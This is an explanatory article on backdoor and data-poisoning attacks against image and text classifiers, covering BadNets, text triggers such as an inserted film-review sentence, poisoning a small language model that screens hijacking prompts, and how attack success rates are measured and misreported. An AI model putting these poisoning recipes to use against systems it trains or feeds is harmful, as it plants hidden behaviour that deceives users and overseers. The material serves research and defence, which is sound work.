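# Backdoor attacks on image and text classifiers and how reliably their triggers work

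## How poisoned training data puts a backdoor in a classifier

In a backdoor attack, the attacker tampers with a machine-learning model by planting examples that carry a chosen pattern, the trigger, in its training data. The trained model behaves normally on ordinary inputs, but when the trigger appears it tends to give an answer the attacker picked in advance. Most of the research concerns classifiers, which assign each input, such as a photograph or a film review, one label from a fixed list. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, counts *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) as the first attack of this kind. Its road-sign classifier usually recognised stop signs, but labelled more than nine in ten of them as speed-limit signs when they bore a small sticker. The attack does not always work, and its success rate depends on the trigger, the poisoned data, the training and the input.

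### How a classifier learns

The classifiers in BadNets are neural networks, which turn the pixels of an image into one number for each possible label through a long series of multiplications, additions and simple non-linear steps. These numbers are treated as probabilities, and the label with the highest one is the prediction. The result depends on the network's weights, which are the adjustable numbers it multiplies by. A large network has millions of them.

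In ordinary training nobody chooses the weights by hand. An algorithm finds them from examples whose labels are already on file. A loss function scores each prediction, and the score is low when the network gives a high probability to the label on file. One common loss is the negative logarithm of that probability: a probability of 0.9 costs about 0.1, and a probability of 0.01 costs about 4.6. The algorithm changes the weights in small steps so as to lower the total over all training examples:

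Σᵢ ℓ(f(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ)

Here xᵢ is a training input, yᵢ its label, θ the weights, f the network's output and ℓ the loss. Finding the best weights is too hard in general, so training only finds weights that do well enough.

The loss compares the network's predictions with the labels in the training file, whether or not those labels are correct. If the file labels a picture of a 1 as a 5, the loss falls when the network predicts 5.

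A network can have a low training loss and still fail on new examples, so users hold back some labelled examples as a test set and measure accuracy on those. This accuracy is a fair estimate of how the classifier will do later if later inputs resemble the test inputs. A backdoor attack breaks that condition by adding a trigger to later inputs that the test inputs don't contain.

### From altered data to altered prediction

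Gu and colleagues began with MNIST, a standard set of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. Their network classified 99.5% of the test images correctly when trained on unaltered data. They used two triggers, a single bright pixel in the bottom right corner and a small pattern of bright pixels in the same place. They copied randomly chosen training images, added a trigger and a wrong label to each copy, and put the copies in the training set. Each altered copy is a poisoned example, and the label the attacker wants triggered inputs to receive is the target label. This is a changed-label attack, because a person looking at the copies could see that their labels are wrong. In a clean-label attack, the poisoned examples have labels that look correct.

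Training then proceeds on the mixed data, and the total loss has a clean part and a poisoned part:

Σ (clean) ℓ(f(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ) + Σ (poisoned) ℓ(f(τ(xⱼ); θ), t)

Here τ(x) is the input x with the trigger applied, and t is the target label. Weights that recognise digits make the clean part of the loss small. The poisoned part is small only if the weights also assign the label t to images with a bright corner. Weights that do both have a lower total loss than weights that only recognise digits, so the same training procedure produces both behaviours. The backdoor is the learned tendency to give triggered inputs the target label while treating other inputs normally.

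Gu and colleagues tested whether one network could both classify digits and detect a backdoor trigger. They had imagined an easier design, in which one network classifies the digit, another detects the trigger, and a last layer picks between their answers. An attacker cannot deliver that design, because the user has specified the network's structure and would notice extra parts. In their experiment, an unmodified network achieved the same behaviour through its weights alone, and some of its first-layer filters had come to respond to the trigger.

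In the single-target version of the attack, triggered images of one digit should receive the label of one other digit. Gu and colleagues tried all 90 such pairs with the single-pixel trigger. They counted errors against the attacker's labels, so a low error means a successful attack. The worst case was 0.09%, for 1s that should come out as 5s. (MNIST's standard test set has 1,135 images of a 1, so 0.09% amounts to one image.)

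Another attack shifted every label by one, so that a triggered 3 was classified as a 4 and a triggered 4 as a 5. This is harder to learn, because the network still has to recognise the digit to give the attacker's label. On triggered digits, the network failed to give that label 0.56% of the time on average, close to its 0.48% error rate on clean digits. The 9s had the highest clean error, 0.99%, and the same error with the trigger, so some of the attack's few failures may be badly written digits that the network would misread anyway.

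Digits are a very easy setting for an attacker because the trigger always sits on the same dark spot. Traffic signs are harder because they appear in camera images at many sizes and angles. Gu and colleagues used a US collection of 8,612 images and a network that finds each sign and classifies it as a stop, speed-limit or warning sign. The triggers were pictures of a yellow square, a bomb and a flower, each about as big as a Post-it note would be on the sign. They trained a separate network for each trigger, with "speed limit" as the target label for stop signs that carried it.

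| Training | Clean accuracy, all signs | Clean accuracy, speed-limit signs | Stickered stop signs labelled as speed-limit signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 90.0% | 88.3% | not reported |
| Yellow square | 89.3% | 82.9% | 90.3% |
| Bomb | 87.1% | 76.3% | 94.2% |
| Flower | 90.2% | 84.7% | 93.7% |

Between 6 and 10 of every 100 stickered stop signs did not get the target label, a far higher failure rate than on digits.

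A sticker covers part of a sign, so it might cause some mistakes even without a backdoor. In a companion experiment, Gu and colleagues trained another network to give signs with the yellow square any wrong label, and showed the same stickered signs to the network trained on clean data. The clean network classified 82.0% of them correctly, compared with 1.3% for the backdoored one. The sticker caused some errors by itself, but the backdoor caused most of them.

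They also put a real yellow Post-it on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The backdoored network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. That figure is the network's score for this one photograph, not a success rate over many signs.

The same attack works on text. Dai and Chen (2019), in *A backdoor attack against LSTM-based text classification systems*, attacked a sentiment classifier, which sorts film reviews into positive and negative. They took 100 negative reviews from a training set of 10,000, inserted the sentence "I watched this 3D movie" at random places, changed the labels to positive and added the altered reviews to the training data. The trained classifier then labelled about 82% of negative test reviews containing the sentence as positive, averaged over five training runs. Longer versions of the sentence raised this to 90% and 95%. Accuracy on ordinary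 reviews was 84.35%, compared with 84.5% without the poisoned examples. The sentence expresses no opinion of the film, so it would give a human reader no reason to judge the review differently.

### Why a clean test set did not reveal the backdoor

*BadNets* considers a user who pays someone else to train a network, checks it on a private test set and accepts it if the accuracy is high enough. The attacker never sees the test set and doesn't need to, because every image in it is clean and the backdoored digit networks did well on clean images. The 2019 journal version, by Gu, Liu and colleagues, reports that these networks had a clean error of 0.45% to 0.67%, against 0.5% for the honestly trained network.

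Gu and colleagues checked that the bottom right corner is dark in every unaltered MNIST image, so no clean test image contains the trigger. Accuracy on clean images therefore doesn't measure how the classifier behaves when the corner is bright. A much larger test set from the same source would have the same limitation.

The backdoors in the traffic-sign networks reduced accuracy on clean images more than the average scores suggest. *BadNets* reports in its introduction that the loss was below 1%, which fits the yellow square and the flower, but the bomb network lost 2.9 points. Accuracy fell most on speed-limit signs, by 12 points in the bomb network. A user who compared the accuracy for each kind of sign with that of an honestly trained network would have had reason to be suspicious. But people who outsource training seldom have one. Even if they did, they would learn only that their network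 is poor at speed-limit signs, which can happen for many innocent reasons and does not point to a sticker on a stop sign.

### How backdoors differ from adversarial examples and other poisoning

A stop sign with stickers on it can also fool a classifier that nobody has tampered with. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) describes adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes chosen to do the most harm, leading a normally trained model to a confident wrong answer. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, made one by putting black and white stickers on a real stop sign. Their classifier gave the sign the wrong label they had chosen in 100% of images taken in the lab and in 84.8% of video frames from a moving vehicle.

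The two attacks would look much alike on the road, but they differ in what the attacker has to adapt. Eykholt and colleagues had full access to their classifier and computed stickers to exploit its existing weaknesses, which determined both the pattern and its position. The BadNets attacker can pick almost any sticker and change the classifier to respond to it, and all three stickers that Gu and colleagues tried worked. The survey *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) makes a similar distinction, saying that a backdoor trigger is meant to work on any input and in any model trained on the poisoned data. The distinction is not perfectly sharp, since researchers have also found single adversarial patterns that fool a model on many inputs, even though nobody tampered with its training.

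Backdoor attacks are a form of data poisoning. Older poisoning attacks simply aim to make a model worse. Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012), in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, attacked a simple classifier trained on 100 images to tell two handwritten digits apart. In the runs they show, one carefully made training example raised the error rate from 2–5% to 15–20%, an increase that anyone testing the classifier could see.

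*Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (Khan and Abusager, 2026) compares the two kinds of poisoning on MNIST. Randomly mislabelling 10% of the training images cut the accuracy of logistic regression, which predicts from a weighted sum of the pixels, from 90.05% to 85.90%. Instead adding a small white square to 10% of the images and labelling those as 0 left accuracy at 89.80%, but the model classified 98.89% of images of other digits with the square as 0. Accuracy does not reliably reveal random mislabelling either. Random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, lost only 0.35 percentage points when 10% of the training images were mislabelled.

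NIST also lists targeted poisoning, in which the attacker wants the classifier to mislabel a few inputs chosen in advance. It needs no trigger and gives the attacker no pattern to add to other inputs later.

### What the attacker has to control

The threat model in BadNets, meaning its assumptions about what an attacker can do, gives the attacker a lot of control. The user supplies the network's structure and the training data, and the attacker trains the network and returns the weights. The attacker may add examples, change the training settings or write the weights in directly. Gu and colleagues mostly poisoned the data, but for some of the digit attacks they also had to change training settings, such as the step size, before training would succeed. Their near-perfect digit results therefore apply to an attacker who runs the training. Someone who could only add images to another person's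 dataset might not have matched all of them. BadNets also covers a user who downloads a backdoored network and retrains it for a related task, in that case recognizing Swedish road signs.

Dai and Chen assumed a much weaker attacker, who can alter part of the training data but knows nothing about the model's structure or the training algorithm and cannot interfere with the training. The roughly 82% success rate on film reviews was obtained under these limits, as was the result of Khan and Abusager, who left the training procedure alone. An attacker may have even less control, as in the clean-label attacks NIST describes, where someone else assigns the labels. For instance, antivirus software may label files that outsiders submit.

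After poisoning the training data, someone must also get the trigger into an input once the classifier is in use. NIST describes backdoor attacks as the only ones in the literature that need control of both training data and test inputs. The survey *Backdoor Learning* (2020) seems to contradict this, stating that backdoor attackers have no additional requirements at the time of use. The two descriptions probably refer to different requirements. Someone still has to add the trigger, for example by putting a sticker on a sign, but doesn't have to query the classifier or compute a new pattern for each sign, as attackers often do to make adversarial examples.

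It is less clear how often attackers have this much control outside the laboratory. NIST considers real-world poisoning difficult because it requires influence over training, but adds that an attacker with little money could control a fraction of some public datasets. The cases it documents are a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its users, Gmail's spam filter and the malware-scanning service VirusTotal. All three kept learning from new material that outsiders sent in, and NIST does not mention a trigger in any of them.

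## What the attack success rate measures

The figures of about 90% for stickered stop signs and 82% for altered film reviews are attack success rates. Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, define this rate as a conditional probability:

Pr [ f(T(x)) = t | y ≠ t ], with (x, y) drawn from D

As in the training formula, x is an input and t is the target label. T(x) is the triggered input, written τ(x) in that formula. The true label is y, and D is the source of the inputs, such as all the road signs a car might pass. The trained classifier f here returns only its top label. The vertical bar means "given that", so the whole expression is the probability that a triggered input gets the target label, given that its true label is different.

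Researchers estimate the probability from a test set because they can't test every input that D might produce. They exclude the inputs that belong to the target class, apply the trigger to the rest and measure the fraction that the classifier gives the target label. If 8,550 of 9,000 inputs get that label, the estimate is 95%.

The formula covers only inputs with the full trigger, so it leaves out clean inputs and false activations by inputs with just part of the trigger. A classifier that gave everything the target label would score 100%, although it would be useless and easy to spot in testing. A success rate means little without the clean accuracy beside it, and many papers leave that out. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 183 papers on defences against backdoors. At AI conferences, about 65% of the defences came with an attack success rate, but only 48% came with clean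 accuracy. At security conferences, the figures were about 80% and 39%.

### Leaving out the target class

The condition y ≠ t excludes inputs that should get the target label even without an attack. Suppose a test set has 10,000 images, of which 1,000 belong to the target class. The trigger flips 900 of the other 9,000 images (10%) to the target label, and the classifier correctly labels 950 of the 1,000 target-class images (95%). Applying the trigger to all 10,000 images and counting every prediction of the target label would give 1,850, or 18.5%, instead of the correct attack success rate of 10%.

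This mistake inflates the success rates of weak attacks most. If the trigger flipped 99% of the 9,000 images, the mistaken count would give 98.6%, which is hardly different. The error also grows as the number of classes falls. With 100 equally common classes, the 10% attack would appear as 10.9%, but with two, as in many text classifiers, it would appear as 52.5%.

Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) followed the stricter definition in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*. They used 5,000 clean test images from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, but only 4,500 triggered ones, because the other 500 already belonged to the target class. Abad and colleagues define the rate as the number of backdoor activations divided by the number of triggered inputs, which leaves open whether triggered images of the target class count.

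Some researchers narrow the group further. Dey and Islam (2026), in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, studied attacks that aim to make a model mistake one particular class for another, such as trucks for deer, so they tested only the 1,000 truck images. *Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?* (2026) uses only inputs that the backdoored model classified correctly before the trigger was added. This filter removes ordinary mistakes, such as a dog that the model takes for a cat with or without the trigger, but not mistakes that the trigger causes by covering or garbling something important, which could also happen in a model without a backdoor.

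### The baseline rate

To measure those mistakes, researchers train a second classifier on unpoisoned data and give it the same triggered inputs. The baseline rate is the share of these inputs that it assigns to the target label. This rate is often low for a small patch on an image, but it isn't always negligible. Gu and colleagues' clean network mislabeled 18% of signs with a yellow square.

The baseline also depends on how similar the classes are. Dey and Islam found that classifiers trained on correct labels mistook 0.1% of triggered truck images for deer, but 6.1% of triggered dog images for cats. A 6.1% baseline hardly matters when an attack succeeds on 95% of dogs, but it matters more after a defence. Deleting suspicious training examples and retraining lowered the success rate on dogs to 24.3%, and the baseline accounts for about a quarter of that.

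Rewriting a text can change it far more than a patch changes an image. Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Rethink the Evaluation for Attack Strength of Backdoor Attacks*, studied two attacks that rewrite the whole text. One uses a style as its trigger, such as that of the Bible or of poetry, and the other uses a particular sentence structure. For each of these attacks, and for a simpler one that inserts fixed words, they trained one classifier on clean data and another on partly poisoned data, then gave both the same triggered texts. The table shows some of their results for BERT, a language model that they trained further as a classifier.

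| Trigger | Texts | Baseline rate | Attack success rate | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted words | Film reviews | 8.92% | 100% | 91.08 |
| Sentence structure | Film reviews | 25.46% | 98.18% | 72.72 |
| Sentence structure | Offensive posts | 3.76% | 99.19% | 95.43 |
| Sentence structure | News | 6.02% | 94.09% | 88.07 |
| Bible style | Film reviews | 79.98% | 94.70% | 14.72 |
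| Poetry style | News | 82.27% | 95.64% | 13.37 |
| Poetry style | Hate speech | 88.55% | 90.04% | 1.49 |

The last column is the corrected measure that Shen and colleagues propose, the attack success rate difference:

ASRD = | ASR(poisoned classifier) − ASR(clean classifier) |

They argue that most of the measured success of these rewriting attacks does not come from the backdoor. Their results support this for attacks that change a text's style. Across four styles, three sets of texts and three language models, poisoning raised the success rate by less than 18 points, and on hate speech by less than 5. The claim is too broad for attacks that change sentence structure. On offensive posts and news, the clean classifiers gave the target label to only 4% to 6% of triggered texts, so nearly all the success came from the poisoning. Film reviews were the exception, especially with an LSTM, an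 older kind of network. The clean LSTM gave the target label to 47.59% of triggered reviews, about half of the attack's 93.08% success rate.

Shen and colleagues trace the high baselines to two causes. Some rewritten texts are unlike anything in the classifier's training data, and a statistical test put 21.1% of the poetry-style film reviews in this group. In other texts, the rewriting changed the meaning so that the target label became correct. For example, one review became "this is the great work of polanski", which is correctly classified as positive.

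Subtracting the baseline can overcorrect, however. If a clean classifier already gives the target label to 80% of triggered inputs, the difference can't exceed 20 points, even for a backdoor that never fails. The clean classifier did not give the target label to 20.02% of the Bible-style film reviews. The poisoned classifier must have given it to at least 74% of those reviews (14.72 of the 20.02 points), so the backdoor worked on most of the inputs where it could make a difference. For hate speech in the style of poetry, the same calculation gives a lower bound of only 13%.

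The measure has smaller faults too. It uses the absolute value of the difference, so a poisoned classifier that gave the target label less often than the clean one would still get a positive score. The difference also includes chance variation from both trained classifiers. Shen and colleagues give a single figure for each setting, with no spread, so a gap of 1.49 points may be due to chance.

Some of the baselines are hard to explain. On the news data, the clean classifiers picked the target topic 80% to 87% of the time. The data has four topics, so a classifier merely confused by the style might pick it about a quarter of the time. The paper's definition of the success rate doesn't mention leaving out articles on the target topic, but including them would not be enough to produce figures this high. Someone should repeat these measurements before others rely on them.

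The uncorrected rate is still useful when a correct baseline is available. If a hateful post gets past a filter, the harm is the same whether a backdoor or a strange style fooled the classifier. The uncorrected rate measures how often that happens, and subtracting the baseline shows how much the poisoning added. Shen and colleagues accept that an attack may use both effects. They suggest judging an attack by the difference between the two rates if its inventors call it a backdoor, and otherwise comparing it with methods for making adversarial examples.

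*Data-Efficient Backdoor Attacks on Code Models via Trigger-Neutralized Counterfactual Scoring* (2026), which covers several tasks including defect detection in program code, reports the baseline next to the success rates. If the average success rate is no higher than the baseline plus one standard deviation, the paper marks the result as "no clear evidence of an injected backdoor" and excludes it from the ranking of methods. This threshold is lenient, but some check of this kind is essential when there are only two labels, because every error on an input outside the target class then counts as a success.

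### Sampling error

A success rate from a test set is an estimate, and its precision depends on the number of tests. For a measured rate p from n independent tests, the usual 95% margin of error is about

1.96 × √( p(1 − p) / n )

With p = 0.95, the margin is about 0.45 percentage points either way for n = 9,000 and 4.3 points for n = 100. This simple formula becomes unreliable when there are few tests and the rate is close to 100%.

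An attack that succeeds in 95 of 100 tests could plausibly have a true success rate anywhere from roughly 89% to 98%. If the true rate were 89%, 100 tests would produce 95 or more successes about 3% of the time, and if it were 98%, they would produce 95 or fewer about 5% of the time. An attack with 95 successes in 100 tests is not clearly more reliable than one with 90. Even 100 successes in 100 tests do not establish a rate of 100%, since a trigger that fails 3% of the time would still succeed in all 100 about 5% of the time.

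The margin of error for tests of a single class falls in between. A rate near 95% has a margin of about 1.4 points on the 1,000 images that Dey and Islam used for each class.

These margins assume that the tests are independent. Frames from one video of a road sign are nearly identical, so 100 frames provide much less information than photographs of 100 different signs. The margins also apply to only one trained classifier. Training again on the same data produces a different classifier, whose success rate may fall well outside them.

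### What an average can hide

The overall rate is a weighted average of the rates for the separate classes:

ASR = Σ w(c) × ASR(c), over all classes c other than the target

Here w(c) is the share of triggered test inputs that belong to class c. In a ten-class problem, a trigger might work on 99% of the images in eight classes and on 20% of those in the ninth. With 1,000 images from each, the overall rate would be 90.2%, which would not show that the trigger usually fails on one class. The overall rate also depends on the mix of test images. If half came from the ninth class, the same classifier would score 59.5%.

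Someone who wants to know the danger to stop signs needs the attack success rate for stop signs alone. But testing classes separately means each rate is based on fewer inputs and has a wider margin of error.

An average success rate can be misleading. Dey and Islam ran four attacks, each meant to make the classifier label one class as another, and without a defence all four succeeded at least 94% of the time. After they deleted suspicious examples and retrained, the truck-to-deer attack succeeded 0.2% of the time and the other three between 24.3% and 24.6%. The average of the four is 18.4%, which is not close to any of them.

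The choice of target label can matter just as much. Turner and colleagues tried the BadNets attack on different target classes, using only correctly labelled images. Even when they added the trigger to 25% of the images in the target class, the success rate passed 50% for only one class. A researcher who tested a single class could therefore have judged the attack fairly effective or a failure, depending on the class.

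### Reproducing reported rates

A reported success rate may be wrong even when it comes with the right definition, a baseline and a large test set. Lyons Keenan and colleagues used backdoored image classifiers from BackdoorBench, a public collection of attacks, defences and results, to test a way of detecting when a network reaches its answer by an unusual internal route. They left out BadNets attacks because they could not reproduce the success rates reported in BackdoorBench.

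They used BackdoorBench's trained classifiers unchanged, so chance differences between training runs can't explain the failure. Something in the files, the triggered images or the testing procedure must have differed, but they report neither the cause nor the size of the gap. They also found that BackdoorBench lists identical clean accuracies and success rates at poisoning rates of 0.1% and 1% for three attacks on one image set, which they take for a data entry error. For two other attacks, some files needed to rebuild the triggered images were missing.

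The results were much better for the seven attacks they kept. On only part of the original test images, the clean accuracies and success rates came within one percentage point of the values for the full test set.

Dey and Islam repeated a published attack called FLIP, which changes training labels but not the images, and reproduced its success rate with one trigger but not another. With a faint wave pattern over the whole image as the trigger, they measured an average success rate of 99.73% over three training runs, against a published 99.8%. With a small patch as the trigger, they measured 32.4% in a single run, against a published 99.9%. Clean accuracy matched the published figures almost exactly in both cases.

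The second result does not refute the published one, because the original experiment put the patch in all four corners of the image and Dey and Islam put it in only one. They acknowledge this difference and base no conclusions on that trigger. But the two versions have the same name, and a reader who saw only the name and the two rates would think one of the teams had made a serious error.

Researchers can also introduce errors when they write up their results. An appendix to the paper by Shen and colleagues lists the same differences for all four writing styles, but the success rates they report show that the differences vary by style. For BERT on film reviews, the difference is 14.72 points with the Bible style and 6.15 with the song lyrics style.

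Published code makes such problems easier to find, and Abad and colleagues found that about 80% of the defence papers they reviewed provide it. But readers cannot tell from code how typical a reported result is. *Understanding Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Vertical Federated Learning* (2026) looks at models that several organisations train together, each holding different facts about the same cases. For one attack, the success rate changed substantially from one pass through the training data to the next and depended heavily on the random numbers used in training. An attack like this can appear successful just because training stopped at a favourable moment.

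## Why success is a matter of probability

Once training has ended, a classifier's weights no longer change, and its prediction is a fixed calculation on the input. The same triggered image therefore normally gets the same label every time. Small exceptions can occur when computers process inputs in batches, as they often do. *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors* (2026) notes that batching can change the order of the arithmetic and so the exact results, which could change the prediction when two labels have almost equal scores. Otherwise nothing in the calculation is random, so it seems odd to call an attack on such a classifier 90% likely to work.

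### Where chance enters

The success of a trigger is a matter of probability because it depends on three things that a success rate does not specify: which input receives the trigger, which model the training run produced, and how the trigger reaches that model in use.

The same trigger can work on one image and fail on another, even in a single model. *One Pixel is All I Need* (2024) examined images on which small white or black squares had failed as triggers. In some of them, the score for the target label stayed low despite the square, apparently because something else in the image suppressed the backdoor. For any given image and model, the outcome is fixed. A success rate of 90% means that the trigger worked on nine in ten of the images tested, and the uncertainty is about whether it will work on the next one.

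Training is also partly random, since it usually starts from random weights and goes through the examples in random order. The attacker may have picked the poisoned examples at random too. Researchers control these choices with a seed, a number that initializes the random-number generator. Two runs with different seeds produce models with different weights, which can be equally accurate on clean images yet respond differently to the trigger.

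How a trigger reaches the classifier matters most when the trigger is a physical object. A digital trigger can arrive exactly as the attacker made it, but a sticker looks different in photographs taken at different distances, at different angles and in different light. *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World* (2020) used real objects as triggers. On one network, the success rate was 100% for the best objects and 69% (±4 points) for the worst. The gap between objects reflects the choice of trigger, but the rate for any one object is an average over photographs in which it looks slightly different.

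All three can go into one formula. Let S(x, m, c) be 1 if input x gets the target label from trained model m under conditions of use c, and 0 if it doesn't. Then

ASR = average of S(x, m, c) over inputs x, training runs m and conditions c

Turner and colleagues define the success rate as an average over inputs only, for a single classifier f. Such a rate describes one model, but readers often take it to describe the attack.

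### Two attacks with the same average

Suppose two attacks both have an average success rate of 50%. With attack A, every trained model gives the target label to half of the triggered inputs. With attack B, half of the training runs produce a model that gives the target label to every triggered input, and the other half produce a model that gives it to none.

If one model receives ten randomly chosen triggered inputs, attack A has a 99.9% chance of succeeding at least once, but only a 0.1% chance of succeeding all ten times. For attack B, both chances are 50%.

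Attacks A and B have the same average success rate, and some experiments also give the same results for both. If researchers train a new model for every trial and test it on one random input, each trial succeeds with a probability of 50% under either attack, so even a million trials would not reveal the difference. If they instead test a single model on many inputs, they will measure about 50% for attack A but either 0% or 100% for attack B, and they would have no way of knowing that another training run could have given the opposite result for B.

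To tell the attacks apart, researchers have to train several models, test each on the same large set of inputs and report the rate for every model. They also need to report the rate for each input across the models, because only that shows whether the models under attack A all fail on the same inputs or each fail on a different half.

| Attack | Success rate of each model | Share of models in which a given input succeeds |
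|---|---|---|
| A, same half of the inputs in every model | 50% in all | 100% for half of the inputs, 0% for the rest |
| A, a different random half in each model | 50% in all | about 50% for every input |
| B | 100% in half of the models, 0% in the rest | 50% for every input |

If a list of all the runs would be too long, the standard deviation of the models' success rates is a useful substitute. It measures how far the rates typically lie from their average μ, and ranges from zero to √(μ(1 − μ)). Attacks A and B both average 50%, but the standard deviation is zero for A and 50 percentage points for B.

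### When every triggered image is the same

A real attack can come very close to attack B. Truong, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Systematic Evaluation of Backdoor Data Poisoning Attacks on Image Classifiers*, tested triggers that cover the whole image, such as a pattern of grey waves. They blended the trigger T into each image x with an opacity α between 0 and 1:

τ(x) = (1 − α)x + αT

At low opacity, the waves are faintly visible over the picture. At full opacity (α = 1), the trigger pattern replaces the picture completely and τ(x) = T, so a triggered photograph of a frog is identical to a triggered photograph of a ship, and the model must give both the same label. The attack success rate is therefore either 0% or 100%, and testing thousands of images provides no more information than testing one.

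In one such setting, on CIFAR-10, the result was 0%. Truong and colleagues attribute this to noise in the training at the moment it stopped and to the fact that the only possible scores were 0% and 100%. The limit on possible scores explains why the result was so extreme, so the noise has to explain why it was 0% rather than 100%. They did not test that explanation by reporting results from other runs of that setting.

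A score of 100% would also have needed careful interpretation. Even a classifier trained on clean data must give the wave image one of the ten labels, and that label could happen to be the target. The baseline rate would then be 100% without any backdoor.

In this extreme case, all the chance comes from training and none from the input. With a fainter trigger or a small patch, the rest of the image still matters, so the attack may work on only some images.

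### What repeated training runs show

Truong and colleagues also ran repeated trials with a black square as the trigger on photographs of flowers. For each of five training methods, they trained 50 ResNet-50 networks (a common type of image classifier), ten for each of five target classes, with a fresh random draw of poisoned images each time. The attack's success rate averaged 82% with ordinary training. One of the modified methods lowered the average to 51%, and its results varied considerably more than those of the others.

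The spread in success across the 50 runs has several sources. The target class strongly affected success, so part of the spread comes from the class rather than from chance in training. Each run also used a new split of the photographs into training and test images. The test set was 5% of about 4,200 photographs, or roughly 170 after leaving out the target class. At a success rate of 82%, a test set of that size by itself gives a standard error of about 3 points. But all the networks started from the same publicly available weights, so the experiment left out most of the variation that random starting weights would add.

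In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (2021), Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues criticised earlier work for relying on few trials and sometimes on a single starting model. For each of their own trials, they drew a new image, new classes and new poisoned examples, and retrained the classifier. A clean-label backdoor attack by Turner and colleagues succeeded in 86 of 100 trials, and a second attack, which hides the trigger from view in the poisoned images, succeeded in 69.

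The reported success rates are 86.00 ± 3.47% and 69.00 ± 4.62%. The number after each ± is one standard error of the average, about half the 95% margin of error for 100 trials, and not the spread between models. Each trial tested one retrained model on one image and ended in success or failure, so an 86% rate cannot distinguish an attack that succeeds on 86% of images in every model from one that succeeds on all images in 86% of models.

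The standard error for the hidden-trigger attack may also be underestimated, because its trials started from a pool of only ten pretrained networks. If success depended entirely on which of these a trial used, the 100 trials would be little more informative about new networks than ten would, and the standard error would be nearly 15 points. Schwarzschild and colleagues were right to vary several things at once, because that makes the average more representative, but it also makes it impossible to tell afterwards which of them caused the failures.

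More recent studies report results by seed, and some of those results are close to attack B's. *Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?* includes an ordinary neural network trained to multiply a handwritten digit by a given number from 0 to 9. The paper adds a BadNets patch to 10% of the training examples and trains the network five times for each target answer.

| Target answer | Average success rate | Standard deviation (points) | Largest possible standard deviation (points) |
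|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.9% | 0.1 | 3.2 |
| 1 | 80.1% | 39.5 | 39.9 |
| 13 | 59.9% | 48.9 | 49.0 |
| 24 | 80.7% | 38.3 | 39.5 |
| 81 | 80.1% | 39.5 | 39.9 |

The last column gives the limit on the deviation for each average, √(μ(1 − μ)). With 13 as the target, the measured deviation almost reaches this limit, which is possible only if nearly every run scored close to 0% or close to 100%. An average of 59.9% over five runs then means three successes and two failures. (This assumes that the deviation was computed by dividing by the number of runs, not by one less.) The other three high deviations fit four successes and one failure. It is therefore likely that no model in the experiment had a success rate near 60% or 80%.

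Clean accuracy averaged between 98.3% and 98.5% for all five targets and varied by at most 0.3 points, so the runs in which the backdoor failed were about as good at multiplication as the others. When the same kind of network added the numbers instead, the patch worked at least 99.8% of the time on average, with almost no variation. The paper describes the attacks on ordinary networks as consistently successful, which is true of this patch for addition but not for multiplication.

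The variation also depends on the kind of trigger. In *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints*, Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues (2026) trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 with five seeds for each of four attacks, poisoning 5% of the data each time. For three of the attacks, including BadNets, the success rate varied by less than half a percentage point. For WaNet, which uses a slight warping of the whole image as its trigger, it ranged from 63.6% to 99.8%, with two of the five runs clearly weaker than the rest. The study's main results come from one run per setting and give WaNet a success rate of 98.5%, which on its own would make it look as dependable as BadNets.

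Tajalli and colleagues got more reassuring results from a second set of reruns, which tested Adap-Patch, an attack designed to make the network's internal representations of triggered images resemble those of ordinary images. The attack had succeeded 92.2% of the time in a single run. They retrained it 14 times, across three target classes. Of the 15 runs, 13 reached at least 80%, and the weakest reached 71.5%. The original figure was therefore not a fluke, though it was not typical of every run. They did not rerun the attack with more poisoned data, a setting in which it had succeeded only 30.1% of the time, so it is unclear whether that low result was bad luck.

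Text classifiers show the same kind of variation. Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, trained a small language model to sort prompts into harmless ones and attempts to hijack an AI system. With 22 poisoned examples, the success rate averaged 68.9% over three seeds, with a standard deviation of 21.7 points. Testing on only 60 suitable texts accounts for a standard error of about 6 points, far less than the observed spread. With 23 poisoned examples, the standard deviation was 2.4 points. Three runs are too few to estimate a standard deviation well, so the difference is probably smaller than it looks. Still, results tend to vary most when there is barely enough poisoned data for the attack to work.

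Lelle attributes the variation to the choice of poisoned examples, some of which may be more effective at implanting the trigger than others. That is plausible, but the experiment can't establish it. A single seed determined the poisoned examples, the starting weights and the order of the data, so any of them could have caused the variation. Separating their effects would take runs that change one and hold the others fixed.

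In their review of defences, Abad and colleagues recommend that researchers repeat their experiments and report the average and standard deviation, but their own table of attacks without a defence gives only averages. One entry is 56.41% for WaNet on MNIST with a ResNet-18 network. Given how WaNet behaved across seeds on CIFAR-10, that average might well combine strong backdoors with failed ones, but readers can't tell from the average alone.

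### Whether a rate near 100% amounts to certainty

An attack with a high success rate can still fail, though some researchers treat its success as practically certain. With 23 poisoned examples, Lelle's trigger worked 91.7% of the time on average, so it failed on about one text in twelve. Lelle nevertheless writes that with 23 or more poisoned examples an attacker can "essentially always exploit the backdoor". The rate reached 100% with 25 and 50 poisoned examples, but each result came from a single run on the same 60 texts, too few to rule out occasional failures.

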